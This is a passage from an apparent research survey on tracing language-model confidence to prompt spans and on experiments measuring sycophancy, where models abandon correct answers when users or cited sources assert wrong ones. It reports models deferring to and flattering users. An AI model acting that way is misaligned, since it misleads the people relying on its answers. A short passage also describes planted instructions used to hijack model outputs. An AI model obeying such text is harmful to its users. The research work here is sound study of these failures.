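Prompts often have far more than 20 spans. *ContextCite* (2024), a method by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, handles hundreds of sentences by fitting a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one. First, the language model answers a question with the full context. The researchers then delete a random subset of the sentences, each with a probability of one half, and compute how probable the original response is given what remains. After repeating this at least 32 times, they fit a linear model:

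log( f / (1 − f) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

In this formula, f is the probability of the original response, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is absent, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. Normally, 32 results are too few to determine 98 weights, so the researchers minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which sets most weights to zero. This technique, called LASSO, works when few sentences matter, as was the case in the researchers' tests. For 95% of the statements that Llama 3 8B generated in a question-answering test, no more than 6 sentences changed the probability by a factor of two or more when deleted. For news summaries the figure was 11.

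A second advantage of using the logarithm of the odds is that independent pieces of evidence add on this scale, because they multiply the odds. With such evidence, a linear model would fit a perfect Bayesian reasoner exactly. The linear model fits the two-passage example badly. Without the penalty, it gives each passage a weight of 1.1, half of the 2.2 rise in log-odds, and predicts a confidence of 0.94 with both passages and 0.63 with neither. The true values are 0.9 and 0.5.

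ContextCite measures how parts of the prompt affect the probability of a response's exact words. This probability is token confidence when the answer is one word, but for a long sentence it also depends on phrasing. A passage can therefore score highly because the model copied its wording, even if the model would have stated the same fact without it.

ContextCite can uncover influences that nobody intended to test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, and when the attack worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one exception, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model also refused without the planted text, so the attribution was probably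 right.

### Gradient methods

Gradient methods estimate how much each part of a prompt affects confidence without deleting any of it. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a gradient is the rate at which confidence changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. This rate can be misleading when measured at the actual prompt. If a span has already pushed confidence close to 100%, small changes to its embeddings have almost no effect, even though the span was decisive.

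Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a reference input, x′, and moving gradually to the actual input, x, adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0 the input is the reference, at α = 1 it is the actual prompt, and at α = 0.5 every number is halfway between its values in the two. The scores add up to c(x) − c(x′). A span's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its tokens' embeddings.

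The scores depend on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey use the example of a target equal to x₁ × x₂, where both inputs are 1. Starting from (0, 0), each input gets a score of 0.5. Starting from (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct because they explain different changes. But a prompt has no obvious zero point, and a row of blank tokens is itself an odd input for a model.

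Expected Gradients averages over many references, such as other questions from the same exam:

EGᵢ = average over x′ and α of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1. Each sample gives a score for every token at once, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of spans. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial chatbots. The intermediate inputs are also mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to actual words.

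### Replacing a span

A researcher can also swap a span for something else. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replace one token with every token in the model's vocabulary:

Aᵢ = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σₜ P(response | prompt with token t in position i) × P(t | rest of the prompt) ]

The denominator averages over all the alternatives, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it in that position. Implausible words therefore have little effect, and the prompt keeps its length. Shilpika and colleagues tried this on eight models but only seven prompts.

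There are far too many possible sentences for such an average, so for longer spans the researcher chooses a few alternatives that match the original in length, position and form:

score of span i = c(original prompt) − average of c(prompt with each alternative in place of i)

The choice of alternative determines what the score measures. Suppose confidence in tin is 70% on the bare question, 40% after "Professor Harris, a metallurgist, says it's lead" and 55% after "Tom Harris, a first-year student, says it's lead". Deleting the professor's sentence shows that it lowered confidence by 30 points. Swapping the professor for the student shows that 15 of those points come from the professor's standing, while the other 15 are lost with either speaker. Deletion cannot separate these two effects because it removes the claim along with the speaker. Experiments on named sources use the source-swap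 design.

### Tracing uncertainty itself

Some recent methods are designed specifically for uncertainty. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents a method for finding ambiguous wording. One of its examples is the question of whether a man in a suit who walked into "the bank" was going to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and "the bank" could be a riverbank.

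Their method, ShaQ, clarifies spans where other methods delete them. One language model finds the ambiguous spans, and a second writes several possible clarifications of each. A third answers the question repeatedly under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups answers that mean the same thing. The value of clarifying a set of spans S is the resulting fall in entropy:

v(S) = H(answers | question) − average of H(answers | question, clarifications of S)

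ShaQ then divides the total fall among the spans using Shapley's formula. The researchers tested whether the total could distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. On AmbiEnt, a dataset of ambiguous sentences, ShaQ had an AUROC of 0.78 with GPT-5.4 mini. Single-span scores, which measure the value of clarifying one span after all the others, had an AUROC of 0.49, about the same as guessing. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, ShaQ had 0.66 with GPT-4, compared with 0.61 for the best alternative. With GPT-5.4 mini, however, an earlier method that scores the whole question did slightly better than ShaQ on AmbigQA.

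A good total does not prove that the uncertainty was assigned to the right span. Lee and colleagues tested this indirectly by asking a language model to play a user and rewrite unclear questions. With ShaQ's scores as a guide, the model changed 5.5 words on average and entropy fell by 0.04. With the earlier method's single score, it changed 6.8 words and entropy rose by 0.06. The differences are small, and no human users took part. ShaQ also writes the clarifications of each span separately, so it gives implausible combinations, such as a bank robber on a river bank, as much weight as sensible ones. It can only find uncertainty that comes from ambiguity, so it misses the effect of a user's clear but false remark, however much that remark lowers the model's confidence.

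In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) applied Expected Gradients to medical exam questions. They adapted two small models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B, to assign probability to groups of answers as well as to single ones. If a model gives 0.1 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.8 to "B or C" without splitting the 0.8 between them, the probability of C is between 0.1 and 0.9. The size of this range, 0.8, is called the credal width and is meant to represent uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge.

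For each model, the researchers scored every token in 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions. They set the embedding of the top-scoring token to zero and measured how much the width changed. This changed the width more than zeroing a randomly chosen token did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.038 in SmolLM3 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.053) and 0.045 in Llama 2 (0.030 to 0.062). XU-RS therefore finds tokens that matter more than average, but the effect is modest, and many of the random tokens were ones few people would expect to matter.

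It is also unclear whether the width is worth explaining. It separated wrong answers from right ones less well than the ordinary probability of the chosen answer did, with an AUROC of 0.63 versus 0.68 in SmolLM3 and 0.60 versus 0.67 in Llama 2. The models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On at least 96% of the test questions, their raw values for groups of answers added up to more than 1 and had to be scaled down, so a token can change the width for C just by raising the value for A.

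*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) looks for uncertainty in a model's internal states. It starts with words that express doubt or certainty, sorted into four kinds: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, it computes a direction in the model's internal state that points from certainty towards doubt. Every token the model generates can then be scored by how closely its state lines up with each direction. For example, when one model answered that Shakespeare never specifies whether Hamlet was left-handed, the word "specifies" scored highest for missing information.

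The researchers computed a U-Space score for each whole answer by multiplying the alignment at the end of the reasoning by the average entropy of the tokens. They tested the score on three open models with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.71. Response length alone reached 0.69, because models write more on questions that are hard for them. Among responses of similar length, the AUROC was 0.52 for length, 0.66 for entropy alone and 0.69 for the U-Space score.

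Braun and colleagues also pushed the models' internal states along these directions, which made a model hesitate over simple questions and suggests that the directions affect behaviour. But the AUROC tests only the overall score, so it provides no evidence that the labels on individual tokens are right. The method also locates uncertainty in the model's reasoning and answer, so it doesn't show which part of the prompt caused it. A researcher could test this by deleting or replacing spans of the prompt and measuring how the U-Space score changes.

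Hardly any work seems to trace stated confidence to spans of a prompt. This gap matters because most users see only stated confidence. The closest research studies the model's internals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another. Researchers could apply deletion or Shapley values to stated confidence, since both work with any number a model outputs.

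### How attributions are tested and how they fail

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge an attribution by whether it predicts the effects of deletions. One test removes the k highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls:

top-k drop = log P(response | full context) − log P(response | context without the top k sentences)

The other test deletes random subsets of sentences, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain, and checks whether these sums rank the subsets in the same order as the actual probabilities. On these tests, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat single deletion, attention weights, gradients and text similarity.

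Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, object that such tests favour methods that are themselves based on deletion. With k = 1, the first test is almost the definition of single deletion, and the second is close to the quantity that ContextCite fits. The best method also varied by model in their experiments. ContextCite had the larger top-1 drop with Llama 3 8B on questions about Wikipedia articles, but AttriBoT, a fast approximation of single deletion, was well ahead with Qwen3 8B.

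Methods often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. Since each method depends on a choice of reference, deletion or replacement, Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report these choices with the scores.

Deleting parts of a prompt can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training. For example, ContextCite uses a passage about Antarctica that contains the sentence "It is also extremely dry". If the earlier sentences are deleted, "it" refers to nothing, and the model's confidence may fall because the text is confusing. Deleting a single word can be worse, because it can reverse a claim. Without "not", "lead does not melt first" makes the opposite claim, so the score for "not" combines the effects of removing one claim and adding another. ContextCite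 deletes half of the sentences at a time, so its scores measure a sentence's effect when half the context is missing, which may differ from its effect in the full context.

Gradient methods have a related problem, because preparing the prompts can change the difference being explained. Achara and colleagues showed this with pairs of invented medical cases. In one pair, adding a test result reduced the credal width by 0.479. Expected and Integrated Gradients need both prompts to have the same number of tokens, so the researchers aligned the shorter prompt with the longer one and padded it. The difference was then +0.003. The scores also added up to +0.003, so they passed the standard accuracy check even though they didn't reflect the test result's real effect. Preparation shifted the difference by at least 0.2 in all four pairs. Researchers can detect this shift by running the model on the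 shorter prompt before and after preparing it.

**Credit for irrelevant text.** In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution methods credit the right parts of a prompt. They hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long essay on other subjects and asked Llama 2 7B for the password. Only the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question should get credit for the answer. With seven common attribution methods, more than half of the total score went to the essay even in the shortest prompts, and over 90% did in prompts of 10,000 tokens. Much of the essay's share went to words such as "the" and "is" and to sentence breaks.

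This result is less serious than it sounds, because small errors add up in a long prompt. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens are relevant and score 10 each, while the others score 1 each. The relevant tokens total 1,000 and the rest total 9,900, so 91% of the score goes to irrelevant text even though every relevant token ranks above every irrelevant one. Such scores could still help someone find the password, but they could not support a claim such as "the user's remark accounts for 9% of the model's confidence". The test also assumes that the essay has no effect on the probability of "Yin", which is hard to guarantee because irrelevant text can change a model's predictions.

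If a model already knows that tin melts first, deleting the handbook page will barely change its confidence, so the page scores close to zero, as an irrelevant page would. Trinh and colleagues studied this by training three open models on cybersecurity texts. They gave the models questions along with six passages, three from the training texts and three from texts the models had not been trained on, and ranked the passages with four attribution methods before and after the training. Agreement between the before and after rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. They also adapted the methods to label each passage as already learned or new. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing would give 50%.

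Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has already learned its contents. That is reasonable for citing sources, but for tracing confidence the low score is correct, since the passage did not change the model's confidence. The low score does not mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model ignores evidence. Running the question without any context shows how confident the model was to begin with.

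### Dependence and justification

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a model to make a statement from sources that support it. If a model gives a wrong answer because it misread a sentence, that sentence caused the answer but does not support it. Attribution methods find causes of this kind. "Dreadful" and "hard" lowered confidence in a correct label, but texts containing those words are presumably less likely to be positive. Some loss of confidence was therefore reasonable, though the scores cannot show whether it was too large.

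Better estimates would not solve this, because the scores depend only on what the model does, while the correct confidence depends on where the passages came from. In the two-passage example, the first passage raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.9, which is correct if its likelihood ratio is 9. If the second passage is a copy of the first, confidence should stay at 0.9. If it comes from an independent and equally reliable source, the odds should rise to 81 to 1 and confidence to 0.988, so a model that stays at 0.9 has ignored evidence. When the model stays at 0.9, single deletion gives each passage a score of 0 and Shapley values give each 0.2, whether the second passage is a copy or independent.

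## Experiments on claims made by the user

An attribution score can show that the remark "I think it's B" lowered a model's confidence in tin by 20 points, but not why. To find out, researchers keep the question and the claim fixed and vary who the speaker is, how reliable they have been, how certain they seem, or whether they will see the answer.

### Approval and updating

There are two main explanations for why a user's bare assertion sways a model. The older one is that models are trained for approval. Developers tune chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that sycophancy was common among commercial assistants and traced it partly to such ratings, as *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts. Perez and colleagues had already found that sycophancy increased with model size and with this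 kind of training.

Shapira and colleagues propose the second explanation, that sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the general process by which models revise their answers based on the context. A model has to use documents, corrections and search results to be useful. It uses the user's claims in the same way, but gives them too much weight.

The explanations make different predictions. If models seek approval, a claim should have more effect when it comes from the user than from someone else, and less when the user won't see the answer. If models update on whatever they read, who makes the claim should matter only because some speakers seem more reliable than others. Both explanations could be partly right, since training for approval may have led models to give users' assertions too much weight.

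An answer may also gain probability just by being mentioned. *Not One Belief* separated the user's stance, such as "I think you are wrong", from the answer the user names. For short factual answers, almost all of the effect came from the named answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes several prompts that can help separate these possibilities. One only mentions that an option is on the list, another mentions a professor who hopes for a certain answer, and a third comes from a user who admits to being nearly always wrong. The first two provide no evidence, and the third is evidence against the user's guess. If a model moves towards the named option in all three cases, it is not weighing evidence.

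### How sure the model was beforehand

A model may also give in to a user's claim because it was already unsure of its answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called MUSE. They gave six open models and GPT-5.4 exam questions on medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. They measured uncertainty by sampling each open model's answer to a question 100 times and computing the entropy of the answers. For GPT-5.4, they took 50 samples per question on 300 questions per subject.

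They then gave the model four options, one of them right. After it chose, they introduced a new, wrong option with the words "Consider this alternative option" and told the model to decide between the two. The switch rate was usually higher when the model's samples had disagreed:

| Model and subject | Switch rate, samples unanimous | Switch rate, samples divided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
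| GPT-5.4, diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, diagnosis | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, business | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Average of all seven models, economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |

Guo and colleagues call the switches in the first column pure sycophancy and those in the second uncertainty-driven conformity. They conclude that earlier studies overestimated sycophancy by counting both kinds together. But roughly 70% of each model's switches in economics were of the first kind, coming after unanimous samples, because the samples were divided on only about 4% of the economics questions for Llama and 10% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's figure of 21.9% comes from only about 30 questions, so its standard error is 7 or 8 percentage points.

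A single mechanism could explain both columns. Suppose a suggestion always divides the odds on the first answer by three. An answer at 60% falls to 33% and loses to the new option, while an answer at 95% falls to 86% and stays on top. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would also switch more often when unsure, so the switches after unanimous samples most need explaining.

**Unanimous samples and certainty.** Guo and colleagues call a model absolutely certain when all its samples agree, which is too strong. If a model gives some other answer 1% of the time, 100 samples will still all agree in 37% of cases, and 50 samples in 61%. At 95% confidence, 100 unanimous samples rule out only that the model gives other answers more than 3% of the time, and 50 rule out only that it does so more than 6% of the time. The open models answered without written reasoning, so their token probabilities could have shown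 directly whether an answer had a probability of 97% or 99.99%.

However, this gap is too small to justify the switches. Confidence of 97% means odds of about 32 to 1, so evidence would need a likelihood ratio above 32 to justify a reversal. An invitation to consider another option might suggest that the first answer was wrong, but it is hardly evidence of that strength.

A more serious problem is that a model's samples can all agree and still be wrong. Gemma 3 27B's samples agreed on about 90% of the questions, although many were expert-level medical problems. If a model's unanimous answers are right only 70% of the time, the odds that such an answer is right should be 7 to 3, and a good adviser should often be able to change the model's answer.

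**Plausibility and claimed expertise.** Models switched more often when the new option was the wrong answer they had chosen most often during sampling. They also generally switched more when "I believe the correct answer is", followed by the new option, replaced the neutral invitation. They switched more still when the prompt said that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had "just reviewed this question" and suggested that option. On economics questions, the appeal to authority made Mistral and Qwen more likely to abandon even unanimous answers. In GPT-5.4, it changed only how the switch rate rose with uncertainty.

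The physician and the economists are third parties cited in the prompt, although Guo and colleagues present this as an effect of the user's expertise. The experiment did not test a user who claims to be a doctor. The main results come from the neutral invitation, in which no one states a belief, so "pure sycophancy" is an odd name for them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to compare models before and after tuning to show that tuning was responsible.

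### The same claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues varied the source of a wrong claim. They tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. They took questions that the models had answered correctly and added one sentence endorsing a wrong option. They chose the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated highest, so that it would be plausible. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, an unnamed acquaintance, a professor or other expert, a textbook or other reference work, or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

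Every kind of source made models adopt the wrong answer on some questions. Experts and other credible sources did so far more often than users, which is hard to explain if the user's approval is the main cause. But users had somewhat more influence than unnamed acquaintances, so it mattered a little that the claim came from the user. The lookup tool was among the most influential sources, and for most models, a user's report that the tool had returned the answer was nearly as influential as the tool itself. A user can invent such a report, so it should carry less weight than a result the model obtained itself.

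In another test, the prompt stated that an independent source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed the source more often as this figure rose, as they should. Following the 90% source can be the right decision even when its answer is false. The questions have up to ten options. With ten, if the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, its answer favours the named option over any other by 81 to 1. A model that gives its own answer 95% and the named option 3%, or odds of about 32 to 1, should then switch. If half of the source's mistakes fall on the tempting wrong option that the researchers chose, the ratio is only 18 to 1 and the model should keep its answer. Switch rates alone therefore can't show whether the models trusted the source too much.

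Shapira and colleagues also had the user and another source endorse different wrong answers in the same prompt. They swapped the two answers between speakers and varied the order of the statements. When models changed their answer, they switched to the more trustworthy source's answer more frequently than to the user's, often by a large margin.

**The private grader.** To test whether models agree with the user because the user is watching, the researchers told them in one condition that the user would see the answer and might reply, and in the other that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, the researchers also told the models that the score depended only on factual accuracy. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both.

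The researchers added a second task to check whether the models had ignored the instructions, because this result would mean little if they had. A model could choose RELAY, which in one version earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, or SAFE, which earned 0.4 points either way. The best choice depended on who would see the response. According to Shapira and colleagues, the models understood who that was and used this information when it mattered.

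The experiment is good evidence against the idea that models calculate what will please the reader. It is weaker evidence about the role of training, because a model that was rated highly for agreeing with users may have learned a habit of agreeing that persists when no user is present.

### The cost of deferring less

A model can appear resistant to sycophancy because it rarely changes its answer for anyone. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that models had first answered wrongly, with a user or a credible source suggesting the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and the credible source's in 27%, while Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was much less sycophantic, but it barely distinguished a credible source from an unsupported assertion.

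This could just mean that Opus 5 was more confident in its first answers. Comparing the same model with and without a mitigation avoids that problem, because the model's starting confidence stays the same. Shapira and colleagues used system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and, in two open models, a method that shifts the model's internal activity. Although the prompts mentioned only users, the mitigations reduced deference to both users and credible sources. The two reductions were correlated, at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

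**Removing 1,000 weights.** The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and these models have billions. The researchers collected 512 examples per model in which it gave way to a user, and estimated how much less likely those responses would become if each weight were zero:

predicted effect = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

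Here w is the weight, and ℓ is the negative logarithm of the response's probability. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest average effects to zero.

On new questions with the same kinds of remarks, the share of answers that changed fell from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Most other abilities changed little, although Qwen lost 3.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

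The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, although the researchers had used no such sources when choosing the weights. The table gives the average rise in the log-odds of the answer that the speaker asserted, based on Llama's token probabilities:

| Claim | Speaker | Original Llama | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, model first wrong | User | 5.91 | 2.95 |
| Right answer, model first wrong | Reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 |
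| Wrong answer, model first right | User | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Wrong answer, model first right | Reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 |

In Llama, removing the weights weakened useful corrections by more than half and harmful ones by 35% to 40%. The trade-off was better in Qwen, where removing them weakened useful corrections by 25% to 30% and harmful ones by 36% to 42%.

The original figures also show that Llama gave far too much weight to both speakers. A rise of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270, which on a four-option question would suit a user who is right 99% of the time. The reliable source multiplied the odds by about 660, but a source that is right 90% of the time justifies a factor of only 27. Llama's overreaction to both speakers fits the view that sycophancy is part of a broader problem.

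When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of Llama's 1,000 weights and 30% of Qwen's matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave matches of 85% and 70%, while a control based on recalling facts gave about 1%. The two behaviours therefore rely on some of the same weights, but many are different.

**Wishes.** The updating explanation fits the models' responses to wishes less well. The researchers also tried remarks such as "I'd be pleased if you said" a particular option. A wish provides no evidence about a fact, so it should have no effect, but Llama changed its answer on 58% of questions, the same share as for ordinary statements of belief. Qwen changed 74% of its answers after a wish and 51% after a statement of belief. Training for approval would explain this, as would a tendency to treat a wish as an instruction.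 Removing the weights also reduced this effect, but it did not consistently reduce flattery or excessive praise of users' work, which suggests that those have other causes.

### Changed beliefs and changed reports

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, start from the view that sycophancy affects only the reported answer. They assume that a model has a belief w, a probability for each possible answer. With probability λ it ignores this belief and repeats the user's view, v. The distribution of its answers is then:

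ŵ = (1 − λ)w + λeᵥ

where eᵥ puts all the probability on v. Suppose a model's belief is 70% tin and 30% lead, the user says lead, and λ is 0.3. The model will answer tin in 49% of samples and lead in 51%. Repeated sampling would show confidence in tin dropping by 21 points, even though the underlying belief had not changed.

In support, Mytsyk and colleagues cite responses whose reasoning supports one answer but whose last line gives the opposite. Their remedy uses the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys without known right answers. It rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. A model produces 64 responses to a true-or-false question, each giving an answer and predicting what percentage of people would say "true". If 40% of the responses say "true" and all of them predicted 25%, each "true" scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47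 and each "false" scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely without using the correct answer.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a response that copies the user receives a lower reward on average than an honest one when the group is large. Training reduced sycophancy in SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, though the proof doesn't guarantee this result. On 100 test questions asked with and without a user's opinion, the share of answers that differed fell from 23% to 4% after training, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%.

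Other results were weaker. With the same ordinary prompt, the share rose by 1 to 3 points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. The researchers trained each model only once. Rewarding the predictions alone worked nearly as well as using the full score, and their theory doesn't explain why. Fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B on examples with known answers reduced the share to 1% and used about one-eightieth of the computing power.

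The experiment also doesn't test the assumption behind it. Training may have made the model report its belief more honestly or made the belief itself less sensitive to the user. Either would reduce the number of changed answers, and the study did not measure confidence.

The private-grader result counts somewhat against the reporting view, since a model that misreported its belief only to please the user would have no reason to do so when the user could not see the answer. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that reason in writing. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that read this activity detected sycophancy 15 percentage points better than one that read only the text. Something had therefore changed inside the model that its text did not show, but the change could have been a tendency to agree as easily as a new belief.

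*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reasons that a genuine change of belief should change a model's confidence scores. Of the three models it compared, the one trained to be sycophantic needed the largest correction to its confidence. However, the formula above also changes output probabilities, so a confidence score alone can't show whether the model's belief changed. Asking a related question might help more. After a user insists that lead melts first, a researcher could ask the model which metal to use in a furnace that reaches only 300 °C. A changed belief should affect this answer too, whereas merely repeating the user's claim should not.

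### The user compared with a stranger

Atwell and colleagues also try to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy with BASIL, their method for checking models against Bayes' rule. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in a deal, given a piece of evidence. They then add a stranger's opinion ("Emma believes" there will be a deal) or the user's ("I believe" there will be). The change in probability when they add the stranger's opinion shows how the model treats opinions in general. They count any further change when the opinion is the user's as sycophancy.

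They tested this on forecasts of how conversations would end, moral judgements and questions about what is acceptable in different cultures. The table gives the shifts in the log-odds of stated confidence:

| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Further effect when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
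| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Starting from 50%, a shift of 1.16 raises stated confidence to 76%, while a shift of 0.08 raises it to 52%. The smallest models responded almost entirely because the opinion was the user's. GPT-4o mini would have had most of its response to anyone's opinion. Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, where users had slightly more influence than unnamed acquaintances.

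Comparing the user with a stranger is sensible but imperfect. The prompt is the only evidence of what Emma, the stranger, thinks, and it may be wrong, so a user's own opinion could deserve slightly more weight. The comparison also assumes that the model's response to the stranger is reasonable, but a model can give strangers' opinions too much weight as well.

BASIL's second measure compares the model's final probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own figures. The user's opinion increased GPT-4o mini's typical error by 0.10 when the model had already raised its probability too far, and reduced it by 0.10 when the model had not raised it far enough. This is largely arithmetic, because the opinion pushes the probability up, which moves a high estimate further from the Bayesian value and a low one closer to it. The calculation also includes only the original evidence,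 so it gives the user's opinion no weight even when the user might know something.

**Remedies.** For cases with known outcomes, Atwell and colleagues corrected each model's starting probability, then multiplied its later odds by the factor by which the correction had changed its starting odds. This made the models more consistent with Bayes' rule, whereas correcting only the starting probability made them less consistent.

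They also retrained Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. For BayesSFT, they took the 600 of the model's own answers that came closest to Bayes' rule when the prompt contained no opinion, and trained it to give the same figures when an opinion was present. For BayesDPO, they trained it to prefer whichever of two candidate figures was closer to Bayes' rule. Both methods reduced the model's errors. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO.

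However, the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66 and 0.29, so the retrained models treated users and strangers more alike partly because strangers influenced them more. The total effect of a user's opinion fell from 1.16 to only 0.78 and 0.70. When the researchers averaged five samples per question, BayesSFT raised this total effect from 0.51 to 0.77. A score based only on the gap between users and strangers would not show these changes.

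### How sure the user claims to be

A user's stated certainty should matter as far as it predicts accuracy. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, were the first to study how sycophancy affects estimates of a model's confidence. They had simulated users suggest answers and sometimes add that they were about 20% or 80% sure. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost when every suggestion was wrong:

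| Model and task | No stated certainty | "80% sure" | "20% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, forecasting | 45.4 | 49.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2 72B, forecasting | 21.0 | 20.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 16.4 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, factual questions | 6.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

The models responded to the user's certainty, but only by two or three points. If users are as accurate as they claim, the difference should be much larger. On a ten-option question with evenly spread mistakes, a suggestion from a user who is 80% sure favours the named answer over any other by 36 to 1. If the user is 20% sure, the ratio is 2.25 to 1. On a yes-or-no forecast, a suggestion that is right 20% of the time is evidence for the opposite answer, yet such suggestions still lowered Qwen2's accuracy by 17 points.

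A small test by Atwell and colleagues found a larger effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, a user's opinion shifted stated confidence by 0.48 in log-odds when it began with "I think" and by 1.11 when the user said they were "pretty sure". The two studies used different models, wording and measures, so they don't establish how strongly models respond to certainty in general.

Sicilia and colleagues also found that suggestions usually made it easier to predict whether a model's answer was right, but changes in accuracy could explain much of this improvement. If a model is right 60% of the time, an estimate of 60% for every answer has a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). If wrong suggestions reduce its accuracy to 15%, an estimate of 15% for every answer has a better score of 0.13. Consistent with this explanation, Brier scores in forecasting improved by 7 to 13 points when suggestions were all wrong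 or all right, but by only 1 to 4 points when a quarter or three-quarters were right.

**Correcting for the suggestion.** A common way to turn a raw confidence signal Z, such as the logarithm of an answer's token probability, into a probability P of being right is Platt scaling:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = αZ + β

Researchers fit α and β to questions with known answers. But the same token probability can mean something different after a user has made a suggestion. Sicilia and colleagues therefore added terms for the user's behaviour, in a method they call SyRoUP:

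log( P / (1 − P) ) = αZ + β + γ₁·u + Z(γ₂·u)

Here u records whether the user made no suggestion, made one without saying how certain they were, or made one with a stated certainty of 20% or 80%. The γ terms let each of these four cases have its own starting point and slope.

The score measures how much better the estimates predicted right answers than the average accuracy alone, where zero means no better and 100% is perfect. In forecasting, when users' stated certainty matched their accuracy, SyRoUP applied to token probabilities scored 5.0% and ordinary Platt scaling scored −0.6%. When users' certainty was uninformative, SyRoUP scored only 0.2%. The method therefore needs information about its users, and even with it leaves most of the variation unexplained. It also changes only the confidence estimate, so the model still gives the answer the user steered it towards.

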